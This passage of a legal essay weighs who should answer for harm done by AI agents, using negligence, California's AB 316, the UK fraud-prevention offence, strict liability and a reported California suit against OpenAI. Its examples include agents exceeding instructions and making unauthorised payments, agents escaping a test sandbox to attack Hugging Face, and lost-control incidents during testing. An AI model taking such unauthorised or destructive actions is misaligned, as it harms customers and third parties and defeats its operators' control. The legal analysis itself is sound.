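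Section 2(b) doesn't cover drift or the agent's own workaround. It requires a completed offence, and paying suppliers early breaks a manager's instruction but no criminal law. Taking the customer's $50,000 might be theft if a person did it dishonestly, but the manager didn't want it or know about it, and a court can't convict a subagent. In the workaround, the lead agent may have had something like a plan, but it isn't a legal person whose intention could count. If it hired an unsuspecting bookkeeper, both the bookkeeper and the manager would be innocent, and there would be no offender, even though a human who planned the same act could go to prison.

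Criminal law may not be the right way to close this gap. Sending the manager to prison for something he had tried to prevent would be unjust, and it wouldn't get the customer's money back. More urgently, the law needs rules that make somebody compensate the victim and give operators a reason to prevent the next case, without requiring proof of a guilty mind.

### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, the customer would have to show that the company owed it a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard, and thereby caused its loss. Some American judges express the standard as a comparison. If a precaution costs *B* and would reduce the probability of a loss *L* by *P*, leaving it out is careless when

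*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a check on every payment call costs $4,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $50,000 loss from 20% to 4%. The check prevents an expected loss of 0.16 × $50,000, or $8,000 a year, which is more than it costs, so a company that skips it is negligent. Negligence depends on what the company did before the agents started, so it doesn't matter whether drift or a workaround caused the loss. The same reasoning applies to the officer's scheme if better supervision would have caught it.

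Blycha and colleagues argue that it is already a weak defence for an operator to say nobody could have predicted what its agents would do. A defendant can be liable if the kind of harm was foreseeable, even if exactly how it came about was not, and in many published cases agents have exceeded their instructions and done things that can't be undone. After MasDrift, a company that runs a deep hierarchy of agents with a payment function can hardly claim to be surprised by an unauthorised payment.

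Reasonable care is harder to define. A court can compare a surgeon with other surgeons, but running AI agents is not an established profession. Cheong and colleagues point out that benchmarks rank models but don't set standards of conduct. Victims may also lack evidence, because without internal logs an outsider can't tell whether a harmful act resulted from poor testing, a risk the company knew about and ignored, or a sensible compromise between two dangers.

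### California's ban on blaming the AI

*California § 1714.46* (2025), better known as AB 316, bars defendants from arguing that an AI system they developed, modified or used autonomously caused the plaintiff's alleged harm. It took effect on January 1, 2026.

The California Legislature's official analysis, *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), gives the example of a company that sells navigation software for self-driving cars and skips some safety tests to save money. A car meets an unmarked road closure, speeds up instead of stopping and injures a pedestrian. The company can't argue that the software's decision to accelerate was an independent cause. But it can still dispute causation or foreseeability, and argue that the carmaker should share the blame for leaving out a manual override.

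TechNet, a lobby group for technology executives, objected that the bill would create strict liability, or liability without fault. That seems wrong about the final text, which expressly keeps the other defences. The pedestrian still has to prove that the company did something wrong. The law may change little, since, according to the analysis, nobody had yet tested the "autonomy defense" in court. Its main value is that victims won't have to wait the years it might take judges to reject the argument.

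In the payment case, AB 316 would stop the company from arguing that the subagent acted on its own, which is the natural excuse for both drift and the workaround. The company could still try to shift some of the blame to a freelance bookkeeper, because the law allows evidence about the fault of "any other person or entity". A subagent is presumably neither, so here too a company may be slightly better off if its agent hires a human.

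### Failing to prevent fraud

Under Britain's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, a large organisation is guilty of a criminal offence if an employee, agent, subsidiary or anyone else who provides services for it commits fraud intending to benefit the organisation or its clients. Nobody in charge needs to have had a guilty mind. The offence came into force on September 1, 2025, and carries an unlimited fine. An organisation counts as large if it meets at least two of these three tests: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million, and assets above £18 million.

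Prosecutors don't have to prove that any director knew about the fraud. The organisation has a defence if it can show that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or that it was reasonable to have none.

Suppose a sales manager uses a chain of agents to send customers inflated bills so that the company meets its targets. The company would be guilty unless it could show that it had reasonable procedures in place, however many agents stood between the manager and the bills.

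The offence would not apply to any version of the supplier payment. It still requires a dishonest person to commit the underlying fraud, and nobody is dishonest in the drift and workaround versions. The purchasing officer is dishonest, but he intends to benefit his cousin, not his employer, which is the victim.

The design could still be useful for agents. A legislature could make operators liable for failing to prevent certain unauthorised acts by their agents, whether or not any person intended them, with the same defence of reasonable procedures. The operator would have to prove it had been careful, which makes sense because it holds the logs. For example, it could show that software outside the model checked every payment against the original request, and that it had tested its reviewers with faulty invoices. The danger is that companies would write procedures mainly to show to a court.

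### California's suit against OpenAI

The first major test of these ideas may come from the attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. It relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. California's new frontier AI law did not require OpenAI to report the attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

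Bonta's case is about what people did before the attack, so he doesn't need to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack another company. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the complaint, which calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI allegedly tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta also alleges that the company misled the public about safety. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27.

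*California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reports that Bonta, at a press conference, rejected the idea that "we can pass off the blame to machines". *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesman, without blaming the machines, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He also pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. The comparison with other labs could help OpenAI if it shows that the company was as careful as its competitors. But it could also help Bonta, because a problem that every major lab had identified was foreseeable.

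The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. The total could be much larger if the court counted every misleading statement, or every customer who relied on one, as a separate violation. The state's other requests probably matter more. Bonta wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up any profits from the alleged violations.

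The court has not ruled on these allegations. A similar suit over the supplier payment would be more complicated, because the court would have to divide blame among a model developer, a software vendor and a finance department.

### The case for strict liability

Strict liability would make an operator pay for the harm its agents cause even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. Cheong and colleagues favour it for defined categories of harm, because fault is hard to prove when several companies shape an agent's behaviour. They would also shift the burden of proof to defendants who control the evidence. They cite the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which combines strict liability for defective products with presumptions in favour of victims who can't see how a product works. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to adopt it. The directive compensates only natural persons,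 so it would not help the customer in the payment example, which is a company.

The earlier figures show how strict liability would differ from negligence. With the payment check in place, there is still a 4% chance each year of losing $50,000, an average loss of $2,000 a year. Under negligence, the customer bears that loss because the company was careful, while under strict liability the company bears it. If the agents save the company only $1,500 a year, it would keep using them under negligence, even though they do more harm than good overall, but would stop under strict liability. If they save it $10,000 a year, it would keep using them under strict liability and pay for the damage. Strict liability seems to give the right result in both cases.

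But the calculation assumes that the company can estimate the risk and afford the loss, and a small firm may be unable to do either. It can't inspect the model, and a change by the developer could alter the agents' behaviour overnight. Blycha and colleagues worry that strict liability would discourage the use of agents if operators had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. Insurers need to know how often losses occur, and few companies have published such figures for agents in ordinary use. A firm with $100,000 in assets also can't pay for a $5 million loss, whatever the liability rule. It might give up a useful agent, or use it anyway and go bankrupt when something goes wrong, leaving the victim with nothing.

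Liability can also lead companies to hide their role in what an agent did. *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that AI providers might discard logs or split their systems across companies and countries to avoid liability. They might also make users approve an agent's actions afterwards, so that any harm appears to result from the user's decision. Strict liability removes one reason to destroy evidence, because claimants don't have to prove carelessness, but a company could still destroy any record that the agent was its own. A presumption against operators that fail to keep records would help discourage this.

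The argument for strict liability is strongest for harms that are easy to foresee and limited in size, such as an unauthorised payment. The operator decides whether any agent can make payments and can cap the amount. Rare disasters are harder to deal with. For these, it may make sense to require insurance or a bond in advance and to put more of the cost on the developer, who can test the model and spread the loss over many customers.

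Lawmakers would have to define these categories themselves. Operators could hardly call an action unforeseeable if they had reserved it for their own approval, but making them strictly liable only for reserved actions would let a company reduce its liability by reserving less. It would also leave a careful manager who wrote "issue nothing before I approve" worse off than one who wrote nothing.
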